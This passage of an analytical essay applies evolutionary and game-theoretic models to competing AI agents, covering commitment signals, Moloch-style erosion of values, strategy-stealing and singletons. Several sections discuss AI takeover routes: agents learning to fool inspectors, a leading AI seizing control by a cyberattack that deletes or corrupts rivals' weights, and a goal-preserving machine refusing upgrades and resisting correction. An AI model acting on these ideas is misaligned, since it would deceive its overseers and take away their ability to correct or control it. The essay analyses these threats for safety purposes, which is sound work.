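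In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987), the visible sign is a blush. Blushing may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people trust someone who is known to blush. Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*. According to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), Frank treats emotions as commitment devices. Guilt holds people back when they would gain from cheating, and anger makes them punish cheats even when punishing leaves them worse off.

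For AI agents, inspection could replace blushing as a sign of commitment. Suppose that agents meet once, that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and that committed agents help only partners that pass an inspection. If committed agents pass 90 per cent of the time, each earns an average of 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 in a population of its own kind. A calculating agent that never helps earns 3 whenever it passes, so it does better in that population only if it passes more than 60 per cent of the time. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, but it has to keep working as calculating agents learn to imitate committed ones. Training agents to pass an inspection may teach them to look committed without being so.

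In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that the game theory behind Frank's account depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximisation", which they regard as thoroughly discredited. Roughly, Gauthier thought it could be rational for people to adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and to keep cooperating even when cheating would benefit them. But when the moment comes, cheating is still the better move. This is less of a problem if the disposition comes from selection rather than choice, because an agent with fixed weights cannot reconsider its disposition in the middle of a deal, although its owner can replace the agent afterwards.

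Frank's argument is a reason to expect selection to favour motives that calculation cannot easily override, but it does not imply that those motives are kind. A visible desire for revenge is also a commitment, and a reliable bodyguard may care about nobody except his employer.

### A being that can neither repay nor harm

Reach and motive both matter when a powerful agent deals with someone who has no power. Suppose that AI agents run hydroelectric dams for competing firms. An agent can save the fish downstream by releasing extra water in dry months, but this lowers the agent's fitness by 1 unit. The fish cannot help the agent in return or harm it, and no customer or regulator is watching the river.

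An agent that saves fish gains nothing from returned favours or reputation, and the fish do not carry its disposition, so *rb* is zero. Competition between groups also selects against this disposition. All the benefit goes to the fish, which are outside the population of agents, so having more fish-savers only weakens a firm.

Suppose fish-savers make up 80 per cent of the agents in one firm and 20 per cent in another of equal size, and saving fish lowers an agent's fitness from 10 to 9. The firms' average fitness is then 9.2 and 9.8. In the Price equation, selection between firms contributes −0.09 and selection within them −0.16, for a total of −0.25. Dividing this by the overall average fitness of 9.5 shows that the fish-savers' share falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent in one generation. Regrouping the agents cannot turn this into a gain, because fish-savers leave fewer copies than other agents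 whichever firm they are in.

The disposition could survive if it came with a trait that benefits the agent. Perhaps an agent that cares about the fish also cares about its customers, and gains 2 units because they trust it. It would still be 1 unit ahead after the unit it loses by caring about the fish. But a variant that cared about customers and ignored the fish would keep both units, so it would take over if it could arise and earn the same trust.

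Customers might distrust that variant if they could inspect it. An agent that cares only about those with power could be a bad partner for anyone who might become weak later. People sometimes treat moral rules as binding on everyone, whatever their group, and *A commitment account of norm externalisation* argues that such norms helped cooperators find each other by committing them to the rules. Agents that follow rules without exceptions might attract partners for the same reason. The fish would then benefit from a commitment that helps the agents attract partners. This works only if customers can see how an agent treats beings that have nothing to do with them, and take it as evidence of how the agent will treat customers.

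Humans have a mixed record with powerless beings. They keep animals in factory farms on an enormous scale, as the calculation for the fish would predict. Yet some people campaign to end factory farming, although the animals cannot reward them. Schneider-Joseph thinks Hendrycks's analysis needs to explain these campaigners, particularly since they have a real chance of success. By-products and commitments could each explain them, but both explanations rest on features of human psychology that AI agents may not share. An agent strong enough to have no rivals would also not need customers' trust, and whether it saved the fish would depend on what it already cared about.

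## Whether competition wears away values that cost something

An agent that saves fish spends resources on something that brings it no advantage. People value many other things that use resources without bringing an advantage, such as leisure, beauty, or keeping a promise that nobody could enforce. If agents without these values grow faster, competition could gradually remove such values, even from a population in which nobody cheats a partner.

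### Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gave the best-known version of this argument, though Bostrom had earlier described evolutionary scenarios with a similar ending. Moloch was an ancient god who supposedly demanded child sacrifice, and the essay takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* explains. The argument has five premises:

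1. Agents compete for something, such as profit, votes or survival.
2. From time to time, an agent can get more of it by sacrificing something else it values.
3. Agents that make the sacrifice do better, and the rest have to copy them or disappear.
4. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead of anyone else, and the value is gone.
5. Technology keeps creating new opportunities of this kind and weakens the obstacles that used to prevent them.

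Alexander concludes that unrestrained competition will eventually destroy every value that doesn't help agents compete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all benefit if everyone used filters, but they can't punish those who refuse, so they fail to coordinate. In another, bidders at an auction pay far more than a dollar for a dollar. Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where token charges drove out accuracy, is a similar case among AI agents.

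Many human values have survived competition so far, and Alexander gives four reasons. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that nobody has to sacrifice anything, human bodies limit how much an employer can demand, companies and politicians have to please people to succeed, and people can agree on rules. The bodily limit already looks weaker for AI. Employers have to let staff sleep because exhausted people do bad work, but an AI agent doesn't need sleep.

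Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are completely selfish. If they are only 95 per cent selfish, kindness may still win. A little unselfishness can help people agree on rules and enforce them, but if it lowers an agent's fitness and the agent's copies inherit it, selection will reduce it. Millidge replies that competition produced human values in the first place, but this covers only values that help people cooperate, not values that bring no advantage.

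### Good values with a built-in disadvantage

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to find the hardest form of the problem. He first set aside two narrower questions. One is whether humans can compete as workers. He thinks that in the long run they can't, but that human values might still do well if AI systems work on people's behalf, just as a security guard hired by parents serves their care for their children. The other is whether good aims are harder to give to an AI than easily measured ones, such as getting clicks. If they are, people with good aims will have weaker AI systems.

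Even if engineers solved that problem, two others would remain. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so both would gain from an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. He worries more about the second problem, which is that some good values put an agent at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything. He thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough.

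His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose agents racing to settle the universe can travel 1 per cent faster if they burn up each galaxy they reach. An agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal, would sign a treaty against burning them because it needs the material. The locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn them.

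A universe of locusts might still contain some of what people value. Locusts that had to fight rivals and build spaceships would need to be very intelligent, and Carlsmith thinks any mind that can model itself and the world may be conscious. He is less hopeful about kindness, because the niceness that competition rewards doesn't usually extend to the weak.

The difference between the two problems also explains why repeated encounters can solve the free-rider problem but not this one. Suppose every agent in a market plays tit-for-tat with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and some agents also spend half a unit per meeting on saving fish. Over ten meetings, the fish-savers earn 15 units and the others earn 20. Nobody has refused to help a partner, so there is no free rider to punish, and more meetings widen the gap. An agreement wouldn't help either, because the other agents have nothing to gain from one.

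### What a small disadvantage does over time

Suppose two agents start with equal resources, which grow by 10 per cent a period if the owner reinvests everything. One agent does so. The other spends a tenth of its growth on helping others, so it grows by only 9 per cent. After *t* periods, the generous agent's share of their combined resources is

1.09<sup>*t*</sup>/(1.09<sup>*t*</sup> + 1.10<sup>*t*</sup>).

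| Periods | Generous agent's share | Its resources, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 48% | 2.4 |
| **50** | 39% | 74 |
| **100** | 29% | 5,529 |
| **200** | 14% | 31 million |
| **500** | 1% | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The generous agent never becomes poorer, and in the 101st period it gives away about 55 times what it started with. It does, however, lose influence relative to its rival. That loss is serious if both need the same customers, computing power or territory, but much smaller if the generous agent can simply keep what it has.

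The calculation also assumes that generosity always slows growth. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, because sellers compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Customers who admire the generous agent could offset its 1-point disadvantage by giving it more business, but the fish have no money to spend. Growth might also depend on something other than spending. If both agents are already expanding as fast as physics allows, what they do with the territory behind them won't slow them down.

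### Postponing generosity

The generous agent could also wait to give. If it reinvests everything for 100 periods, it keeps half of the combined resources and has 13,781 times what it started with. An agent that gives steadily will have given away about 614 times its starting resources by then and will still have 5,529 times those resources. Waiting therefore more than doubles the total available for helping others.

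The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) stated a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can later use it for whatever they want.

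Christiano begins with a world where such an AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the rest. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties can expect to end up with 1 per cent, so humans as a whole can expect 99 per cent. He credits this argument to Jessica Taylor and discusses many ways the assumption behind it could fail.

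Wei Dai objected in the comments on the post that an AI that respects its user's wishes may also respect the user's mistakes, and that people may be unable to understand, let alone copy, the best strategies of a much more capable rival. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy themselves. They could ask the AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it, instead of telling it to start a car company. But he shared the worry that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

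They also discussed people who care less about the distant future than such an AI does. Christiano thought this difference might give the AI only a one-time advantage, and Dai answered that a one-time loss could still be very large. In the growth example, if the generous agent gives away a fifth of its resources at the start and then reinvests everything, its share drops to 44 per cent and stays there. With a permanent 1-point disadvantage, its share falls below that level after 25 periods and keeps falling.

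Agents can't postpone acting on some values, however. An agent that wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible can build up resources first, but it can't go back later to save fish that die this summer. An agent that refuses to lie has to refuse during the competition, when lying might help it win. Carlsmith counts such constraints among the ways strategy-stealing could fail, along with the need to protect vulnerable humans and the time that careful agents spend thinking while their rivals act. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which could disadvantage anyone who wanted to reflect first.

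Carlsmith concedes that he gets to choose the rival when he looks for such failures. A real rival might be held back by constraints of its own, and locusts might never appear, in which case selection couldn't favour them. But he also sees a steady pressure towards locusts, because agents that begin to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it only as a means.

An agent that postpones its generosity also risks losing the value while it waits. Until it gives, it behaves just like an agent without the value, so selection neither removes the value nor preserves it. Suppose that in each period, 1 per cent of the waiting agent's resources pass to copies that have lost the value. After 100 periods, agents that still have it control 18 per cent of all resources, compared with 29 per cent for a steady giver whose copies never change. Preventing such changes also takes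 resources, which gives an advantage to rivals that don't care what their copies value.

### When growth stops

Waiting makes most sense if the competition will eventually end, and growth on the scale in the table can't continue forever. If the two agents' combined resources can grow only a thousandfold, they run out of room after about 75 periods, and the steady giver then holds a third of the total. If they can grow a millionfold, the agents run out of room after about 150 periods, and the steady giver holds 20 per cent. Once nothing is left to claim, the steady giver could spend its share as it liked without falling further behind, provided nobody could take that share by force.

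In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt put the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent. He therefore estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The estimate depends on almost all of that value being lost if attack is easier and almost none if it isn't. Another comment gives the usual reason for optimism, which is that space is so large that whoever reaches a place first can defend it with few resources against attackers who have to come a long way. The same comment adds that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they are too big to dodge.

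Greenblatt says the question is unclear, and nobody has experience of wars between galaxies. He also points to vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. If agents could trigger it, one with very few resources could destroy everyone else's. The 80 per cent also does not apply to ordinary markets, where a generous firm may be able to defend its servers against any attack and still lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

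### Whether competition between groups could help

Competition between groups can't preserve a value that benefits only outsiders, because acting on it weakens the group. A firm that gives up a tenth of its growth to save fish falls behind one that gives up nothing, just as in the table.

Groups can make their members share the burden equally. If a law required every firm to spend a tenth of its growth on the fish, all of them would grow by 9 per cent and none would fall behind the others. But the law would have to cover every competitor. Alexander considers whether an authoritarian society could protect its values by restricting competition at home, and concludes that it would probably lose to unrestrained societies abroad. If 99 per cent of resources were under the law and the other 1 per cent grew by 10 per cent per period outside it, the outsiders would catch up after about 500 periods.

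To prevent this, the society would have to stop the outsiders from growing or bring them under its law. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable control over competition, at least from locust-like values. But this frightens him, because a power strong enough to stop locusts from spreading could also impose tyranny or end learning and experiment.

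## How a single dominant agent ends selection between agents

An agency that could enforce one law on all its competitors would be a singleton. Bostrom describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

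Several very different arrangements would count:

- **A world government.** It could be a democratic republic or a dictatorship.
- **A superintelligent machine.** It would have to be so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans.
- **Shared values.** If all advanced cultures came to want the same things, those cultures together would form an agency in Bostrom's broad sense.
- **A self-enforcing moral code.** The code would tell its followers to favour one another, which could give everyone else a reason to adopt it.

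Suppose followers of such a code help only each other. As before, helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and checking whether a partner follows the code uses half a unit per meeting. If a share *x* of agents follow the code, a follower gains 2*x* − 0.5 per meeting on average, and everyone else gains nothing. Agents therefore benefit from joining once more than a quarter have joined, and the code can then spread until every agent follows it.

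A singleton could contain huge numbers of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, provided it has some way to settle disputes at the top. It doesn't have to be a tyranny, since it could be a machine that enforces a few background rules and is almost undetectable in daily life. Yudkowsky argued in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) that people could create a singleton that does nothing nasty, and that this might be better than many agents relying on constant defence and deterrence. But Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

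### Why selection between agents stops

The argument that a singleton ends selection between agents follows from Lewontin's conditions:

1. Selection between agents requires several agents whose heritable differences affect their success.
2. A singleton has no rivals and can stop any from arising.
3. Selection between agents therefore cannot change the dispositions of the agency at the top.

Tyler reaches the same conclusion in *One Big Organism* by imagining that all dominant organisms fuse into one. Without competing agents, selection has no variation to act on. He adds in *The Second Superintelligence* that such an organism would be effectively immortal and would not reproduce.

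The second premise is true by definition, so the argument doesn't show that a singleton could exist or last. It also doesn't address selection among a singleton's parts. When there is only one group, the between-group covariance in the Price equation is zero, so any change must come from within the group. If the earlier example had contained only the group with eight altruists, nothing would have offset their losses.

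For a single machine without competing parts, the equation reduces to *w* Δ*p̄* = *w* Δ*p*, and the fitness *w* cancels out. However successful the machine is, its disposition changes only to the extent that it changes itself, suffers errors or lets others change it.

Under a singleton, competition no longer rewards kindness. Returned favours and reputation encourage cooperation because partners can withhold something, so a machine that needs nothing from others can cheat without loss. Weaker agents can't join forces to restrain it, because a singleton is by definition stronger than all of them together. If the singleton were a world republic, voters could still remove cruel officials, but that check would come from the constitution rather than from outside rivals.

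Kindness also no longer puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Without its faster-growing rival, the generous agent that gave away a tenth of its growth would become just as rich as before, but nobody else would have more. A singleton could spend a tenth of its growth on saving fish for as long as it existed.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that a singleton might be the only way to keep competition from destroying what people value. He rejected what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to keep improving things because it has done so in the past. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success. He saw no strong reason to be confident that evolution will go well or that it will go badly.

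Both of his scenarios involve uploads, another name for the brain emulations in Shulman's argument.

In the first scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their mental work. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient, so competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a wealthy and complex society that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom thinks a world without any beings whose welfare matters would be worthless, though he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such. He admits that the most efficient bundle of modules might resemble a human mind, but sees no good reason to count on it.

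In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, art, friendship and play helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but in future, constant repetitive work, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, might serve those ends better.

Modern life is a poor guide to whether this could happen, because people's desires don't match what would now maximise their offspring. If they did, men would be eager to donate sperm. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let economic growth outpace population growth and raise incomes. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion after a year, and no economy could keep their incomes above the bare minimum.

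Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail, and gives three reasons to doubt it. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates. Auditors might also check an agent's abilities directly, using fewer resources, much as lenders now read bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. Finally, some costly displays have little value in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth at Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

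### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and do things for their own sake eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are the fitness-maximisers, which give up whatever doesn't help them spread. The eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as the generous agent did. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

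He sees only two remedies. The first is to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original and so avoid almost all copying errors. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing such changes might require a static society without experiments. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

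The second remedy is to change the fitness function, the rule that links an agent's traits to its success. Laws and institutions already do this. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This would preserve more of the gains from outsourcing than a ban, because agents could still outsource the tasks where it helps most. Fitness-maximisers that don't threaten the others could remain, and many would be useful.

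For example, suppose eudaemonic agents grow by 9 per cent a period, fitness-maximisers grow by 10 per cent, and both hold equal resources. A tax that moves half a percentage point of growth from the fitness-maximisers to the eudaemonic agents leaves both growing at 9.5 per cent, so neither gains on the other.

Bostrom gives three reasons why eudaemonic agents couldn't simply pay for their own way of life. Stronger competitors might rob them or capture the government. Some of them, or their offspring, might lose their eudaemonic preferences. If a million people all want such agents to exist in the distant future, each can leave the expense to the others.

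If only one country adopted the tax, it would fall behind, like Alexander's authoritarian society. Its economy would grow by 9.5 per cent a period, while a country of only fitness-maximisers that started equally rich would grow by 10 per cent. The first country would hold 39 per cent of their combined resources after 100 periods and 9 per cent after 500. Selection would have moved from individuals to countries. Bostrom adds that governments might foresee this and abandon the policy long before then. A singleton could keep the tax because it would face no competition at a higher level. He therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

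### Whether only a singleton could do this

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2025) calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could prevent such a future.

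Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than a world government. Independent powers that could jointly stop anyone from breaking their rules would count as one, even without a central government. Bostrom also imagines a war in which some eudaemonic agents join the winning side in return for a permanent guarantee of safety, and he says this alliance would be a kind of singleton. Because he uses the term so broadly, his claim is partly true by definition.

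Narrower agreements are a more serious exception. Countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without creating a power that controlled everything else. In the Turkish fishing community of Alanya in the 1970s, licensed fishers drew lots for fishing locations, moved to the next location each day and enforced the system themselves. Each such agreement changes the fitness function for only one practice, so preventing Bostrom's scenarios this way would take a new agreement every time somebody found another way to profit by sacrificing something valuable.

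Better technology might help rivals keep agreements. For instance, they could deposit money that they lose if they break their word, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. But each side must trust that the other hasn't tampered with what they build. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write disarmament software that looked honest but could be fooled. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

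The third condition, strong defence, doesn't require a singleton. Before ships could reach them, the Andaman Islanders could go on hunting and gathering no matter how productive farmers elsewhere became. In the tax example, the first country ends up with a small share of the total, but after 100 periods it has more than 8,000 times its original resources. If nobody can take those resources, its way of life can continue. Bostrom's claim holds here only if the aim is to protect a share of all resources, including those that nobody owns yet.

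Assadi also gives a lower bound for the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that one is inevitable if all three conditions fail:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have already failed. He doesn't propose any numbers. Someone who gave each condition an even chance of failing would get at least 12.5 per cent, leaving aside extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI. To get the bound below 1 per cent with three equal chances, each would have to be under about 22 per cent.

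Patience might also protect some values in a world without a singleton. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses Christiano's argument that selection favours agents that care about the distant future, whether their aims are selfish or generous, because they invest more and spend less. Tomasik agrees that far-sighted altruists might survive, but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and armies plan ahead too, and an egoist who expects to live for a billion years has just as much reason to be patient.

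### Selection inside a singleton

Even if a singleton has no rivals, its parts may still compete. Companies, politicians and people seeking status compete within a state. Tyler points out that selection also happens within bodies, where many more cells arise than survive. A world government or a shared moral code would contain many agents that could compete, while a single machine might contain few or none. But if the machine ran millions of copies of itself, variants among them could spread.

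Suppose that one copy in a million changes so that it obtains 10 per cent more computing power than the others each period and uses it to make more copies. Its descendants would make up half the population after 145 periods. The singleton can stop them without catching every variant. If inspectors remove a share *d* of the variants each period, the variants' numbers relative to the normal copies change by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*), so they decline if *d* is above about 9 per cent. If a variant could double its relative numbers each period, inspectors would have to remove more than half of its copies each time to make it decline.

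Inspection takes resources, but this matters less to a singleton than to a competing group. A firm that spends 5 per cent of its income on policing its agents may also lose customers to a firm that doesn't, whereas a singleton loses only that money. The harder problem is recognising the variants, which may spread because they fool the inspectors, like the programs that misled the judges in Harris's model.

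Tyler raises the same difficulty with parasites, such as computer viruses in a machine singleton. Complex engineered systems have always been prone to them, and removing the last few is rarely worth the effort. A singleton determined to end selection completely would also have to control the evolution of its useful partners, which might include people, in case they overtook it.

A singleton might still allow selection among the agents inside it. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton could use evolutionary methods to create diversity if this served its goals, and his own remedy uses taxes and subsidies to favour some agents over others. Such a singleton would act as a breeder on a world scale, and kindness could spread or disappear among its agents depending on what it rewarded.

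### Rivals in space

A singleton on Earth might one day face competition from another civilisation, or from its own distant colonies if they broke away. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, mentions that competition becomes a problem again whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that a singleton afraid of alien rivals might hurry to build more powerful successors. Without time to check that they shared its goals, it could lose those goals before any rival appeared.

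To keep colonies from breaking away, Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. The checks on new colonies would improve with technology until the chance of a defection approached zero. The singleton could also delay colonising space until its methods were good enough.

The checks have to improve quickly, because over very many generations of colonies, defection can become almost certain even if its chance in each generation approaches zero. Suppose the chance of defection in generation *n* is 1/(100 + *n*), so that it falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent by generation 900. The chance that no generation has defected by then is only 100/1,000, or 10 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of defection instead starts at 1 per cent and halves each generation, the total risk stays below 2 per cent forever.

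### Decay and drift without rivals

Rival states can threaten a state, but they can also help correct it. Bostrom notes that if a state stagnates, others may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and new inventions and examples of better government can reach it from abroad. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. To reduce this danger, a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself.

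In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay as many other large systems do. Old firms grow more slowly, software becomes harder to change until someone rewrites it from scratch, and empires fall. When outside threats weaken, officials can devote more effort to fighting each other over privileges. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that stronger government can weaken the competition that keeps cultures well adapted, letting them drift into dysfunction.

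Hanson's examples come from human institutions, and Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large bureaucracies. A machine might rewrite its own software more easily than a government can rewrite its laws. But Hanson's concern shows why the end of selection need not mean stability. A decaying empire usually has neighbours ready to replace it, but a singleton has none, so if it decays, selection may start again among its fragments. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time that Earth will support life.

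Values can also change while a singleton stays strong. Tomasik points out that human values have shifted a great deal even when evolutionary pressure on them was weak. Such change is especially risky when there is only one agent. If a million independent agents each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their concern for others, about 990,000 will still have it after one year. A single machine with the same chance will probably keep its concern that year, but if it doesn't, no other agent can preserve that concern. Over a century, the machine's chance of losing it at least once rises to 63 per cent.

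### What would fix its dispositions

With no competition to shape them, a singleton's dispositions would depend on where it started and how it changed. An AI's starting dispositions would come from its design and training, including any selection among earlier versions. Developers might intend one goal and produce another, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a carelessly built AI could pursue something people find pointless. In his San Diego talk, Millidge said that if a single AI dominates, alignment (getting AI to have the goals people intend) is "kind of the only thing that matters".

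After that, the machine's goals would give it a reason to prevent further change. An agent that wants to save fish can expect to save fewer if it later stops caring about them. Boudry and Friederich mention the general idea, called instrumental convergence, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. The idea is that self-preservation and gaining resources serve almost any goal, so AI systems might seek them without having undergone natural selection. Preserving one's goals is useful for the same reason.

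Suppose an upgrade would let the machine save 20 per cent more fish but has a 30 per cent chance of destroying its concern for them. On average, it would then save 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as many fish, so it should refuse. It should accept only if the risk is below about 17 per cent. But if refusing meant a 50 per cent chance that a rival indifferent to fish took over, the machine could expect to save only half as many, and the risky upgrade would be the better choice. A singleton has no rivals, so it can wait for a safer upgrade.

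A dominant agent would also have good tools for staying the same. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, that error correction can protect stored information, and that a system whose goals have drifted could be reset to an earlier state. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives a trusted overseer the power to undo changes the agent would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer. The overseer would need to understand the altered version well enough to judge it, which may be difficult if the change made that version much more intelligent.

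A kind disposition would not always protect itself from being changed. A machine might help whoever is in front of it without having any goal about how many it helps in future, so it would have no reason to refuse an upgrade that ended the habit. A machine with the goal of helping others would have a reason to refuse, but so would one with a cruel or pointless goal, which would resist people's attempts to correct it.

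## How many agents could become one, and what the winner would be like

A singleton would start with whatever dispositions it had when its last rival disappeared. Many agents may compete before one becomes a singleton, so the length of that competition matters. If a randomly chosen agent had taken control of the well-mixed trading market at the start, it would have been a helper nine times out of ten. After 26 months, it would more likely have been a non-helper.

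Some dispositions make an agent more likely to win, so a real winner would not be a random draw. What it would be like depends largely on how it wins. It might pull ahead early, conquer its rivals after a long competition, or merge with them by agreement. There may also never be a winner.

### An early lead

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly similar power coexist. He leans towards the second, because to take control early an AI would have to improve itself much faster than its rivals could catch up.

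Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead and all the competitors improve at the same rate. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 128 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every seven weeks, the leader is only twice as capable, and if it doubles every 28 weeks, the leader is 19 per cent more capable. Millidge notes that training a new model now seems to take three to six months, so a seven-week lead is shorter than one round of retraining. An AI might improve faster by rewriting the software around its weights or by learning as it works, but he is unsure how far that could go.

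The leader would also have to turn its ability into control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way, since an AI that broke into a rival's computers could delete the rival's weights or quietly corrupt its training. Gaining political influence or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than the few months available.

AI models have recently held the lead only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of the changes were too small to mean much. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch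 AI also finds that since January 2026 the best openly published models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average.

Whether a small lead could grow depends on how much improvements in AI speed up further improvements. In the basic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress would keep speeding up without extra researchers or computing power if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raised the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. A developer with better algorithms would then also have the higher growth rate, so its lead would widen. Below that threshold, a follower with the same resources would gradually catch up.

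Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would cross the threshold if each extra point on Epoch's index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the recent gain at roughly 9 per cent per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, spread over the 16 points by which Claude's score had risen since early 2025. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9 per cent is an average for the whole period, and they see signs that the most recent points raised productivity more than the earlier ones.

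They also warn that if progress took off, small differences in skill between firms or countries could become large differences in power. But the acceleration might be limited to skills that are easy to test, such as making code run faster, or it might stall for lack of data or computing power. An AI that was much better at optimising code would not necessarily be able to defeat its rivals.

A firm's lead is weak evidence about a singleton. Epoch's index measures test performance, not power, and a firm may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. The count also follows models instead of firms, so o1 counted as a new leader when it replaced o1-mini, though both are OpenAI models. Even a firm with a long lead depends on customers, chip suppliers and a government that could shut it down. GPT-4's year at the top did not give OpenAI control over its competitors. Short leads don't rule out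 a singleton either, because leads could lengthen if research accelerated, and a singleton could form through a late conquest or a merger without any early lead.

If an AI did win early, most of its dispositions would come from its design and training. Competition between agents would have had little time to remove values that put an agent at a disadvantage, so concern for strangers that the AI had learned from human writing might survive. Competition between developers could still do harm, because a company trying to finish first might skip tests or choose the model that most impressed its judges.

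The concern would be more likely to last as one of the AI's goals than as a habit, because the AI would have no reason to protect a habit. Nobody would get a second attempt at building the winner. Millidge points out that when many AIs have similar power, developers can learn from the faults of the first ones and correct them in the next.

### Late conquest

A winner might also emerge after generations of competition. Assadi describes how a state could conquer the world after growing much faster than the others. By his figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. Faster growth might not be necessary if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not. It might not be enough either, because a nuclear-armed coalition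 with 5 per cent of world output could still hold off the rest.

By then, selection between groups would have had time to favour unity within groups and success against outsiders. A superorganism of willing copies would have both. In Choi and Bowles's model of early human groups, the altruists who spread were those who also fought outsiders. A late conqueror might likewise be altruistic towards its own members and hostile to everyone else.

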